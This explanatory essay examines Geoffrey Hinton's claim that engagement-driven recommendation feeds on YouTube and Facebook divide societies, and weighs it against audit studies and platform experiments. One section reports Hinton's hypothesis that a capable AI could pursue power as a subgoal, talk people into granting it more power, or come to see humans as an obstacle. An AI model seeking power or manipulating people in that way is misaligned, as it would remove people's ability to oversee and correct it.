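# Geoffrey Hinton on social media recommendation algorithms and political polarization

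## Hinton and how recommendation systems choose what to show

A recommendation system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each available item and chooses what to show next. These systems fill YouTube's home page and most social media feeds. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern artificial intelligence, believes they have already done serious harm by dividing societies into groups with no shared reality.

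Hinton was born in London in 1947, studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. He works on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each connection contributed to an error. At the University of Toronto, where he has spent most of his career, he and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever designed AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. Its success led much of the field to take neural networks seriously. Google, which owns YouTube, bought their company the next year for $44 million, and Hinton divided his time between Google and the university for a decade. He resigned from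 Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, and said part of him regretted his life's work. In 2024 he and John Hopfield received the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that underlie machine learning with neural networks.

### From billions of videos to one list

A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and needs no predictions. Engagement-based ranking orders items by how much engagement they are likely to produce, meaning measurable behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. YouTube began with a cruder method than either. By its own account, in 2008 it ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page, which not many people watched.

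Google's engineers have since described YouTube's recommendation system in a series of conference papers. Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, used one neural network to gather candidate videos and another to rank them. As The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) explains, the first network cut a library of millions of videos down to a few hundred. It gave every video a position in a space of many dimensions, then computed a position for each user from the average position of the videos they had watched, along with their searches, location and demographic details. The videos nearest the user became the candidates. People with similar histories therefore get similar suggestions. In YouTube's example, a tennis fan may get jazz videos because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz.

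By 2019 several such methods ran side by side. One matched topics, and another counted how often people had watched two videos together. The newest addition is a language model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes turning each video into a short string of codes and training a version of Google's Gemini model to write the codes of the video a user would click next, based on roughly the last hundred videos that person had watched. The model now supplies candidates on YouTube, and it shows a wider range of videos than its predecessor did. Among long videos, 2.6 times as many different ones made up 95% of what it showed, and among short videos, 13 times as many did.

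With only a few hundred candidates left, the system can do more computation on each. A second network takes in hundreds of features of the video, the user and the moment, and predicts several responses at once: the probability of a click, a like or a dismissal, and the time the user will spend watching. It learns these from logs of what users did. Asking people directly would give better evidence of what they value, but Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, point out that this costs too much at the necessary scale. They also acknowledge that logs are a weak substitute, since a person can click on a video and end up not liking it.

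The platform then has to decide how much each predicted response should count, and YouTube has changed its approach more than once. Ranking by clicks alone rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so in 2012 the company added watch time, and views quickly fell by 20%. Later it added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Time spent on videos that earn four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime", and a model predicts the ratings that the great majority of viewers, who never fill in a survey, would give. In the 2019 ranker, engineers multiplied the predictions together, using weights they tuned by hand.

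In the present system, another learning procedure does part of that job. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models*, describe a large network that predicts clicks, saves, dismissals and watch time, and a second component that uses those predictions to pick the action with the highest expected reward. Engineers train this component by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices to raise a numerical reward. People still define the reward. Google keeps the exact definitions of many of its labels and metrics private, so outsiders know which kinds of behaviour count but not how much. In one home-page experiment, teaching the network five extra predictions raised valued watch time by 0.05% and reduced how often low-quality videos were shown by 0.24%. The engineers treat changes of that size as meaningful because each arm of such a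 test typically holds tens of millions of users.

### A worked example

Suppose a calm news report and an indignant clip about the same event are the last two candidates for the top place on someone's home page. The numbers in this example are invented, but the click rates are ordinary. Half of all YouTube channels and videos have click-through rates between 2% and 10%, according to YouTube's *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs*.

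| Video | Chance of a click | Expected minutes if clicked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm report | 5% | 4 | 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 |
| Indignant clip | 9% | 3 | 0.09 × 3 = 0.27 |

The score is a video's expected viewing time per showing. In 100 showings, the report gets 20 minutes of viewing and the clip gets 27, so the system ranks the clip first. People who open the report watch it for longer, but fewer people open it. The calculation doesn't include politics, anger or truth, so the system would rank two cookery videos with the same figures in the same order. The example assumes that indignation draws clicks. Evidence from real feeds is needed to establish whether they lean towards extreme material.

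YouTube's 2016 ranker estimated roughly this quantity in a single step, using weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which are clicked showings divided by unclicked ones. Weighting each clicked showing by the minutes watched changes the odds to total minutes watched divided by unclicked showings. That gives 20/95, or about 0.21, for the report and 27/91, or about 0.30, for the clip. Both are close to the scores in the table because most showings end without a click.

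The order depends on what the designers chose to count. If 80% of the report's viewing time earns four or five stars, but only 50% of the clip's does, the report gets 0.16 valued minutes per showing and the clip gets 0.135. The report then moves to the top, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Real systems also contain terms that this sketch leaves out. YouTube trains classifiers on human evaluators' judgements and uses them to demote what it calls borderline content, such as conspiracy theories, and to promote authoritative sources on news topics.

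Whatever the user does next goes into the log, which is used to train the next version of the model. Users tend to click on items near the top of a list whether or not those items suit them best, so once the clip is in first place, it will get some clicks because of its position. If the model treats all those clicks as signs of interest, it will raise its estimate for the clip and keep it there. Zhao and colleagues call this a feedback loop and built a partial remedy. A small side network estimates how much of each click is due to position, and the ranker leaves that part out when it scores new candidates. The correction raised engagement by 0.24%. They concede that other biases of this kind may be unknown and unpredictable.

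### Hinton's research and recommendation

Hinton did not build YouTube's system or co-write any of the Google papers described above. He contributed indirectly through his earlier work on backpropagation, which is used to train almost every kind of neural network, including recommenders. Two of his other papers relate more closely to recommendation.

*Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Collaborative Filtering* (Salakhutdinov, Mnih and Hinton, 2007) describes a way to predict how many stars a person would give a film, using the ratings of many other people. The data, released by Netflix, contained just over 100 million ratings of 17,770 titles by 480,189 users. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network of two layers in which connections run only between the layers. One layer held a user's known ratings, and the other held hidden units that switch on or off, each of which could come to represent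 some pattern in people's tastes. To predict a missing rating, the network used the known ratings to calculate values for the hidden units, then used those values to calculate the rating. Most people had rated only a small fraction of the titles, so the researchers gave each user a separate network covering only the films that user had rated, and made all the networks share the same connection strengths.

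The method slightly outperformed a carefully tuned version of matrix factorization, the leading alternative. The two made different mistakes, and a blend of several versions of each had an error more than 6% below that of Netflix's own system. A smaller finding anticipated today's feeds. Netflix had disclosed that certain users had rated certain films without revealing the ratings, and using this information improved the predictions significantly. According to the paper, the fact that someone has rated *Rocky 5* is already a good clue to the kinds of film they like. Users' behaviour thus carried information beyond their stated opinions, but the network was trained to predict those opinions, not to win clicks or keep people watching.

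The other paper concerns networks that learn several tasks, where adjustments that help with one task can spoil another. Hinton and Robert Jacobs presented a way around this at a summer school in 1988, and Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues published the full version in 1991 as *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. It uses several small "expert" networks and a gating network that decides which expert should handle each case. Each expert has to produce the whole answer, and the gate shifts responsibility towards those that do better than the current average, so the experts come to specialize. In a test of distinguishing four vowels in recordings of 75 speakers, the mixture was no more accurate than an ordinary network but needed only about half as many passes through the data.

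Nearly three decades later, YouTube's ranker had a similar difficulty, since training a network to predict clicks can conflict with training it to predict satisfaction. Zhao and colleagues, citing the 1991 paper, adopted a newer variant of the mixture of experts in which all the prediction tasks share a pool of experts and each task has its own gate. In live tests against a small conventional network, eight experts raised the engagement measure by 0.45% and the satisfaction measure, which came from user surveys, by 3.07%. A conventional network that used as much computation raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%. The Gemini model that now gathers candidates is also a mixture of experts. The technique helps a system meet targets that the company chooses, and the outcome of the worked example depended on that choice.

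### Echo chambers, filter bubbles and polarization

People often use several terms interchangeably when they argue about feeds and division. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly see views they already hold and few rebuttals. A filter bubble is one-sided exposure produced by personalization rather than by the user's own choice of sources. A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that leads a user to steadily more extreme content. These three terms describe what people encounter, while polarization occurs between groups and takes two forms. Ideological polarization is growing distance between groups' opinions on political issues. Affective polarization is growing dislike and distrust of the opposing political side, regardless of how far apart the groups are on issues.

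In a hypothetical town, residents are arguing about whether to close the high street to cars. One opponent of the plan reads only the newspaper that opposes it and spends every evening with friends who agree. This is an echo chamber, and no algorithm helped create it. A second resident once watched a video about parking, and now their home page shows only mild complaints about the closure. This is a filter bubble, but it isn't an echo chamber, because the resident's colleagues defend the plan every lunchtime, or a rabbit hole, because the videos never get angrier. A third resident does go down a rabbit hole, where each recommendation is angrier than the last, from parking tips to calls for sabotage. The recommendations also include increasingly furious replies from the plan's supporters, so the exposure is extreme but not one-sided. The third resident finds it all ridiculous and keeps the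 same opinions as before.

So far nobody in the town has changed position. Suppose the two camps now meet every month in the town hall, with no feeds involved, and their positions drift apart over a year. Supporters who wanted car-free Sundays come to want a permanent ban, and opponents who would have accepted a trial come to reject any restriction. If they still lend each other ladders and trust each other's word, the town has polarized ideologically but not affectively. The town could just as easily polarize affectively but not ideologically. Both camps might still be willing to settle for car-free Sundays, as they were a year ago, but refuse to shop in each other's stores or believe anything the other side says. That change would show up clearly in a survey about neighbours but not in one about traffic.

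## Hinton's argument, step by step

Hinton uses these terms more loosely. He doesn't specify whether he means ideological or affective polarization, and what he calls an echo chamber is often closer to a filter bubble. He has made his case in talks and interviews, usually a few sentences at a time, and it became more definite between 2023 and 2025.

### What he said, and when

In May 2023, the week he announced that he was leaving Google, Hinton listed dangers of AI on the American television programme *PBS NewsHour*. One of them was "encouraging polarization by getting people to click on things that make them indignant". According to the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas, *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he said no more about it and moved on to the danger he had come to discuss, AI taking control from people. He said that plenty of others were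 talking about the other dangers, which he called very important and didn't want to distract from.

The following month, at the Collision technology conference in Toronto, Hinton described six harms, including echo chambers. The University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves* lists the others as bias and discrimination, unemployment, fake news, "battle robots" and the existential risk to humanity. According to CTV News, Hinton said that online echo chambers existed before large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and would probably continue. He left open whether AI would ease the problem or make it worse. He also added escalation to his argument. Innovation Leader (2023) quotes him on big companies giving people things that are "more and more extreme" until they end up in an echo chamber. The magazine took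 this as a warning about chatbots trained on rival opinions, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that echo chambers existed before large language models.

In his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024, printed in full in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*, Hinton said that AI "has already created divisive echo-chambers" by offering people content that makes them indignant. This was the first short-term risk he named, but the order may reflect timing more than seriousness, because he listed the harms he considered present (echo chambers, mass surveillance, phishing) before those he expected soon (engineered viruses and autonomous weapons). Four days earlier, in a Stockholm interview published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he answered a question about the greatest risks of AI without mentioning echo chambers.

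Hinton gave his fullest account in June 2025, in an interview with Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He now named YouTube and Facebook and said their policy for choosing what to show next was causing the division. The argument below comes from this interview.

He didn't repeat it when he spoke to the comedian Jon Stewart that October. He came closest when discussing political advertising, in another transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He said that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used voters' Facebook data to target advertisements in the Brexit campaign, and that nobody had properly investigated whether this decided the result. He added that with enough information about someone, "you know what will trigger them". Provoking people is central to both cases, but a political consultancy does it to change votes, while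 a platform that sells advertising can profit whoever wins.

Hinton spoke about division again in a November 2026 interview with The Guardian. *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) focuses on his view that people might have been better off without AI. In Sina's Chinese translation, *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), Hinton says that failing to manage the risks of AI could lead to a huge gap between rich and poor, serious cultural problems, mass unemployment and a society torn apart. He doesn't mention feeds, and he is describing a future he thinks people can still avoid, so the remark shouldn't be read as a newer version of the Nobel speech.

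### The premises

On the podcast the argument comes out in pieces, and Bartlett supplies some of the links. In order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A premise about business: platforms such as YouTube and Facebook earn money from advertising, and they can sell more of it when people click more.
2. A premise about psychology: people enjoy being indignant and click on things that make them so.
3. A premise about software: a system that shows people whatever they will click on will therefore show them material that confirms their beliefs and becomes more and more extreme.
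4. A premise about society: people who get their news this way stop sharing a reality with people who see something else.

Hinton himself brought up profit, indignation and extremity. Bartlett introduced the idea that feeds confirm people's existing biases, and Hinton agreed by repeating the phrase. Hinton said "we don't have a shared reality anymore" just after Bartlett remarked that personalization was pulling people's realities apart.

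The business premise is somewhat outdated because YouTube no longer ranks videos by clicks alone. Hinton's point still holds if "clicks" means engagement in general, but then indignation has to keep people watching as well as get them to open a video. If viewers' ratings count heavily, it also has to leave them satisfied. He told Bartlett that showing balanced material would bring in fewer clicks and less advertising, a prediction that a platform could test.

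Very little of this argument depends on AI. An editor whose pay depended on clicks would have the same reason to print infuriating stories. Machine learning lets a platform estimate what will work on each of billions of people, so it could make that old incentive much stronger. When Hinton said in Stockholm that AI had created the echo chambers, he left out that people chose what to maximize. The 2025 version of his argument focuses on that choice.

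### From indignation to confirmation

Bartlett asked what "indignant" meant, and Hinton said it was being sort of angry but feeling righteous. As an example, he said he would immediately click on a video of Donald Trump doing something crazy. This helps explain why indignation and confirmation might go together, since such a video gives someone who already thinks badly of Trump another reason to do so, along with the pleasure of being right.

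But people also get indignant at attacks on their own side. A Trump supporter might click just as fast on a clip of a comedian insulting Trump's voters. A system that maximized indignation could fill that person's feed with the most obnoxious opponents it could find. The supporter would then see opposing views every day, nearly the reverse of an echo chamber, and might come to loathe the people who hold them. To conclude that feeds that provoke indignation also confirm people's views, Hinton must also assume that people click more on attacks against the other side than on the other side's attacks against them. If that assumption is false, feeds could still produce affective polarization, but by exposing people to their opponents.

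### From indignation to escalation

Viewers can prefer indignant content without their feeds becoming more extreme. If every video were scored from 0 for the mildest to 10 for the most extreme, and one viewer clicked most often on videos at level 4, a system that maximizes clicks would learn to recommend level 4 videos and keep recommending them. The feed would be angrier than a calm news bulletin, but it wouldn't get angrier over time.

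The feed escalates only if the viewer's taste changes with exposure, so that yesterday's video no longer excites them and they click only on a more extreme one. How extreme the videos become depends on how long the viewer's taste keeps changing. The table shows how extreme a video a click-maximizing system would choose each day under three invented assumptions.

| Viewer's favourite level | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
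|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rises one point, then half as much each day | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 5.88 |
| Rises one point every day | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

In the middle row, the level never passes 6, however long the viewer watches. A feed can therefore get a little more extreme and then level off, even when the viewer habituates somewhat. A rabbit hole that leads all the way to the extremes requires the viewer's taste to keep shifting, as in the bottom row.

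Another possibility is that everyone always clicks more on more extreme videos, with no habituation involved. In that case the system should show level 10 on the first day. Its recommendations would become more extreme gradually only if something else slowed the change, such as a tendency to recommend videos similar to the last one watched.

Hinton doesn't choose between these accounts. He told Bartlett that "things that are more and more extreme" make people click, which asserts the missing assumption without giving a reason for it. Bartlett offered a different mechanism, in which the algorithm shows people more of whatever interested them last time and, over ten years, drives them further into their beliefs. But a feed can repeat the same material without becoming more extreme. A tennis fan who sees only tennis has a narrower feed but no more extreme a view of tennis. Likewise, the feedback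 loop that YouTube's engineers described can keep one kind of video in first place without making it more extreme.

### The newspaper, the phone and Fox News

Hinton explained the loss of a shared reality by comparing feeds with a newspaper. When everybody gets the same paper, he said, they come across things they weren't looking for, and they assume a story matters because it is in the paper. By contrast, three quarters of the stories in his iPhone news feed are about AI, and he finds it hard to know whether the whole world is talking about AI or his feed is just showing him those stories.

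This example illustrates personalization well, but not the rest of the argument. Those stories need not be infuriating or extreme, and they may well disagree with one another. Hinton has lost his sense of what other people are reading about. That could matter in politics, since citizens who can't tell which problems worry their neighbours will struggle to agree on what to deal with first. This complaint is milder than the claim that feeds push people towards extremes, and it could be true even if that claim is false.

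In his other example, the division comes instead from audiences choosing their own sources. Hinton said that he shares a reality with people who watch BBC news or read the Guardian or the New York Times, and has "almost no shared reality with people who watch Fox News". A television channel sends every viewer the same programme, without predicting what each one will click on. Americans can therefore split into Fox viewers and New York Times readers without a recommendation system, and the result is an echo chamber without a filter bubble. A feed might deepen the split by sending each group more clips from its favourite source, but the example doesn't show that it does.

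It also complicates the comparison with a newspaper. The outlets Hinton trusts are based in two countries and have separate editors, yet he feels that their audiences live in the same world as he does. So people don't all have to read the same paper to share a reality, and it may be enough for their outlets to agree broadly on what has happened. Newspapers didn't guarantee this before feeds existed, because a town with two partisan papers could divide according to which one people read.

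Hinton also pointed to two communities in the United States that hardly talk to each other. They could lose contact without disagreeing more on issues or disliking each other more, and where people live and what they watch on television could also keep them apart. Even if all four premises hold, they show only that feeds push towards division. Hinton doesn't estimate how much of the division comes from feeds, so his claim that platforms are "causing" it could mean anything from a small contribution to most of it.

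### Misuse or loss of control

Hinton told Bartlett that there are two completely different kinds of risk. One comes from people misusing AI and includes all the short-term dangers. The other comes from AI becoming much smarter than people and deciding it doesn't need them. He put echo chambers in the first group, listing them after cyberattacks, engineered viruses and corrupted elections, and before autonomous weapons.

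They look out of place in a list that Hinton introduced as the risks from "bad human actors". A phishing gang clearly fits that description because it breaks the law and means to rob people, but YouTube runs a lawful business, and nobody there needs to want a divided society. Hinton blames the profit motive, which he thinks has served people well when governments regulate it properly.

The grouping makes more sense under the test Hinton gave in Stockholm, where he described the short-term risks as ones in which "people are still in charge, but they're misusing it". His list also included job losses and biased parole decisions, which can happen without malice. The two groups differ in who has control, whatever their intentions. Managers and engineers decide what a recommendation system should maximize, and they can change it. Hinton told Bartlett something similar about autonomous weapons,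 which he considers dangerous even if they do exactly what their makers want.

To explain how AI could take control, Hinton said on *PBS NewsHour* that an AI with a goal will create subgoals, much as a traveller who wants to reach the airport first has to get a taxi. More power helps with almost any goal, so a very capable system might seek power without anyone asking it to. He was still making this argument in September 2026, when Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported him saying that AI could derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if no bad actor is involved. Two months later he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that the trouble would start if a superintelligent AI saw people as an obstacle to getting what it wanted.

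This resembles his account of feeds. A company designs its software to get clicks, and the software ends up promoting content that makes people indignant, which nobody requested. One could treat recommendation systems as a small, early case of AI pursuing a goal in a way its makers didn't intend. Hinton discussed both subjects in the *PBS NewsHour* interview but didn't connect them. The comparison is limited, because a system doesn't need to seek power to rank videos, and its engineers can change its goal.

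Hinton expects a superintelligent AI to be able to talk people into giving it more power, but he didn't link this skill to social media feeds when he told PBS how AI would learn it. He said it would learn from everything people have written, including Machiavelli. He also doesn't say that a divided society would be easier for AI to take over. When Bartlett asked whether a superintelligence might turn people against each other, perhaps with a false warning of a nuclear attack, Hinton replied that it would have so many ways to get rid of people that it wasn't worth speculating about them.

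He does draw a connection through the companies. In the Nobel speech he said there was now evidence that if companies "motivated by short-term profits" create beings more intelligent than people, safety will not be their top priority. He didn't say what the evidence was. The feeds he had described a few sentences earlier, which divide people for the sake of advertising, would be an obvious candidate, but he left the audience to make that connection.

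## Whether recommendations make content more extreme and people more divided

If Hinton is right, someone who keeps watching what YouTube recommends should see increasingly extreme material, and people who rely on such feeds should become more divided than they otherwise would. Researchers have tested both predictions, and the results support him less than his confidence would suggest, though the tests have important gaps.

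### What YouTube recommends

Outsiders can't inspect YouTube's system, but they can create automated accounts and record what it recommends to them. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 such accounts by having each one watch 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds apiece. They scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on which well-known partisans were followed by the people who tweeted it. They then recorded each account's home page and had the account accept the "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row.

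The home pages leaned heavily towards each account's own side. The top recommendation was very right 65.5% of the time for very-right accounts and very left 58% of the time for very-left accounts. About one in six top recommendations to very-left accounts still came from the right, and about one in twelve to very-right accounts came from the left.

There was much less escalation. Very-right accounts got 37% more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at the start, while very-left accounts saw no lasting increase. The very-right videos barely became more extreme. Their average score rose from +0.77 to +0.79, but it had limited room to rise because it covers only videos already at +0.6 or above. The more troubling result concerns 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. Their share of recommendations doubled over the first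 ten steps, from 1.2% to 2.5%, and 36% of accounts encountered at least one. The list is broad, though, and includes socialists and religious conservatives as well as QAnon and white identitarian channels.

An audit of this kind shows where recommendations lead someone who always accepts them, but not what that person would have watched otherwise. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), using the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. They picked 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from a far-right group that made up only about 1% of all histories. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the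 real person had watched. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one in the sidebar.

On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the accounts that copied the person. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline gap was 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for a random home-page video, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. Ten extra far-right videos in the accounts' shared viewing history widened the gap by 0.02 to 0.03. For centrists, it made little difference whether an account followed recommendations or copied the person. The gap also stayed much the same from the first recommended video to the sixtieth, so the recommendations weren't becoming more extreme as the accounts followed them.

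The two studies can both be right. Suppose a man would pick far-right videos for 60 of his next 100 if he chose for himself, and the recommendations alone would give him 40. An audit would show that YouTube is feeding him far-right material, while the counterfactual method would show that YouTube is moderating what he watches. The accounts' histories also differed, since Haroon's team trained each account on a single political category, while Hosseinmardi's copied the more mixed viewing of real people. On the question that matters most for Hinton, whether videos keep getting more extreme as someone watches, neither study found more than a slight increase.

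But automated accounts have no tastes, so they can't get used to one level of extreme content and start wanting the next, as a human viewer might. The counterfactual method also treats the real person's later viewing as that person's own preference. If years of recommendations had already shaped that preference, the method would attribute the algorithm's influence to the user.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues list other limits. Their accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the browsing data left out phones. Their findings also don't cover YouTube before 2019, when it changed its algorithm and said the changes had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. The best-known stories of people radicalized by YouTube date from around that time or earlier, and nobody outside the company can now test the old system.

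### Real viewers and unusual ones

In June 2026, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues published *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, for which they recruited 1,639 American YouTube users. Participants started from one of 24 videos while logged into their own accounts. Some clicked on whatever interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. A browser plug-in recorded what YouTube recommended at each step.

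Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than everyone else when people chose videos for themselves, but not when they followed fixed rules. The current video strongly predicted what YouTube would recommend next, while the influence of earlier ones faded after about two videos. Brown and colleagues call this run of similar videos a "content rabbit hole". They use "radicalization pathway" for a run that gets steadily more extreme, and they found no evidence of one on average. Recommendations narrowed and drifted towards moderately conservative material, whatever the user's party.

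Brown and colleagues' study is new, but its data are from autumn 2020, so they are older than the data behind the counterfactual bots. The researchers collected them from a convenience sample, in a single session per person. None of these three studies covers the Gemini-based model that now helps YouTube gather candidate videos to recommend.

Averages can also hide a few people with very different feeds. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes an earlier analysis of 527 participants. The researchers inspected each person's path and found that 14, or about 3%, had ended up with recommendations that were both extreme and narrow. YouTube has more than 250 million active users in the United States, so even a much smaller share would be a lot of people. But the 3% can't be used to estimate how many users are affected, because the participants weren't a representative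 sample and were following instructions about what to click.

Another study, covered in Newswise's *Subscriptions fuel extreme YouTube video views*, found that most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group of people with high levels of gender and racial resentment, who subscribed to the channels or followed links to them. This makes recommendations look less important, but it leaves open how the subscribers first found the channels, and a single recommendation may be enough to lead someone to subscribe.

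The YouTube evidence partly supports one half of Hinton's premise about software. Feeds do tend to match what people already watch, although much of the matching reflects their own choices. The other half, that the material becomes more and more extreme, looks weak as a description of the average viewer since 2019, but it could still be true of a minority of viewers, and of the system before then. These studies barely test his premise about psychology, because they scored videos by political leaning and not by anger, so a furious rant by a centrist would have counted as moderate.

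### Changing the mix

A one-sided feed divides people only if it changes what they think or how they feel about the other side. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 8,883 Americans using an imitation of YouTube, in four experiments that began between 2021 and 2024. In the first three, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each following video from four real ones. For roughly half of the participants, three of the four took the same side as the last video, while for the rest the four were evenly split. People watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about the issue about a week before and right after watching.

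The mix of recommendations affected what people watched. With slanted recommendations, the liberal share of the videos conservatives chose fell by 12 percentage points. But opinions hardly changed. Both exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations left conservatives 0.03 further right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 further right. The questionnaire could detect changes in opinion, since the choice of opening video did shift moderates' views in the first three experiments.

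In the fourth experiment, people couldn't choose what to watch. They saw a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed at one level or grew more extreme. According to CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, an account from the University of Pennsylvania laboratory involved in the work, the escalating series didn't make viewers' opinions more extreme. The experiment tested fairly directly what happens when a feed does what Hinton fears, but it lasted only one sitting. Liu and colleagues defend the length by noting that the median exposure in comparable experiments was 101 seconds, and that many of those experiments changed attitudes. They don't claim to have ruled out effects that build up over months or years.

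Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, designed experiments that ran for three months in people's own feeds on both platforms during the 2020 presidential election. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication. In one experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 users of each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed. Those people spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Neither ideological nor affective polarization changed significantly.

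The other experiment addressed echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common they were. The median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and only 14.7% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from their own side. Only 6.9% of what the median user saw was openly political, though.

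Facebook then ranked like-minded sources lower in the feeds of some of the 23,377 participants. Those sources supplied 36.2% of what these participants saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Eight measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, showed no detectable change, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Participants who saw less from their own side also saw less uncivil language, though they did not become measurably less hostile. The drop in uncivil language offers some support for Hinton's unstated assumption that infuriating material tends to come from people who agree with you.

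An effect too small to find in three months could still matter over a decade. If feeds raised hostility by 0.05 standard deviations every three months and none of it wore off, the total increase would reach one standard deviation in five years. If each increase faded within weeks, the total would stay tiny. A three-month trial can't show whether the effect accumulates or fades, so its results are consistent with a feed that is harmless or one that gradually makes people more hostile.

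Researchers also dispute what the chronological feed was compared with. Around the election, Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) showed that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group's algorithmic feeds. Part of the trial therefore compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that was limiting misinformation more than usual. This is a serious objection to any claim that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation, but a weaker one to the findings on polarization, because Bagchi and colleagues didn't show that attitudes would have changed under the normal algorithm. Still, Nyhan and colleagues also measured outcomes after the election, when like-minded posts may have been milder than usual.

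### Switching the algorithm on

Both Meta trials removed or weakened something people had used for years. If a feed affects people early on, removing it later may not undo the effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this without the company's help because in 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effect of switching the algorithm on.

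Those who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on current issues. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. The like-minded experiment on Facebook could not have ruled out effects much smaller than that. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these attitudes, as on Facebook.

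This is probably because people had started following new accounts. X's algorithm showed 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed and 58% fewer from news organizations. It favoured posts that drew engagement, and the posts it showed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. Another possible explanation, which Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out, is that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed differed from other users in ways the survey missed.

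This is the best experimental evidence so far that a commercial feed can change political opinions, but it doesn't quite fit Hinton's account. He describes two sides driven apart by material that suits each of them, whereas X showed more conservative material to everyone, including Democrats. The algorithm did promote activists from each user's own side more strongly, which fits his account better. Neither party loyalty nor affective polarization changed. The shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats stayed where they were, but the sample was too small to test this pattern reliably. If the pattern is real, the gap between the parties on these issues grew, which is ideological polarization even though only one side moved.

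X may also be a special case. It has a larger share of political content than most platforms, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But they also cite work in which researchers changed affective polarization by reordering X posts by hostility. That suggests ranking can affect such feelings, even if seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not change them.

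### The people who were hardly online

Sceptics also have an argument based on surveys rather than experiments. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, combined eight measures of polarization from surveys of American adults. Polarization had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. The combined index and all but one of the measures rose more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39. If feeds were the main cause, one would expect polarization to have grown most among the groups that use social media most.

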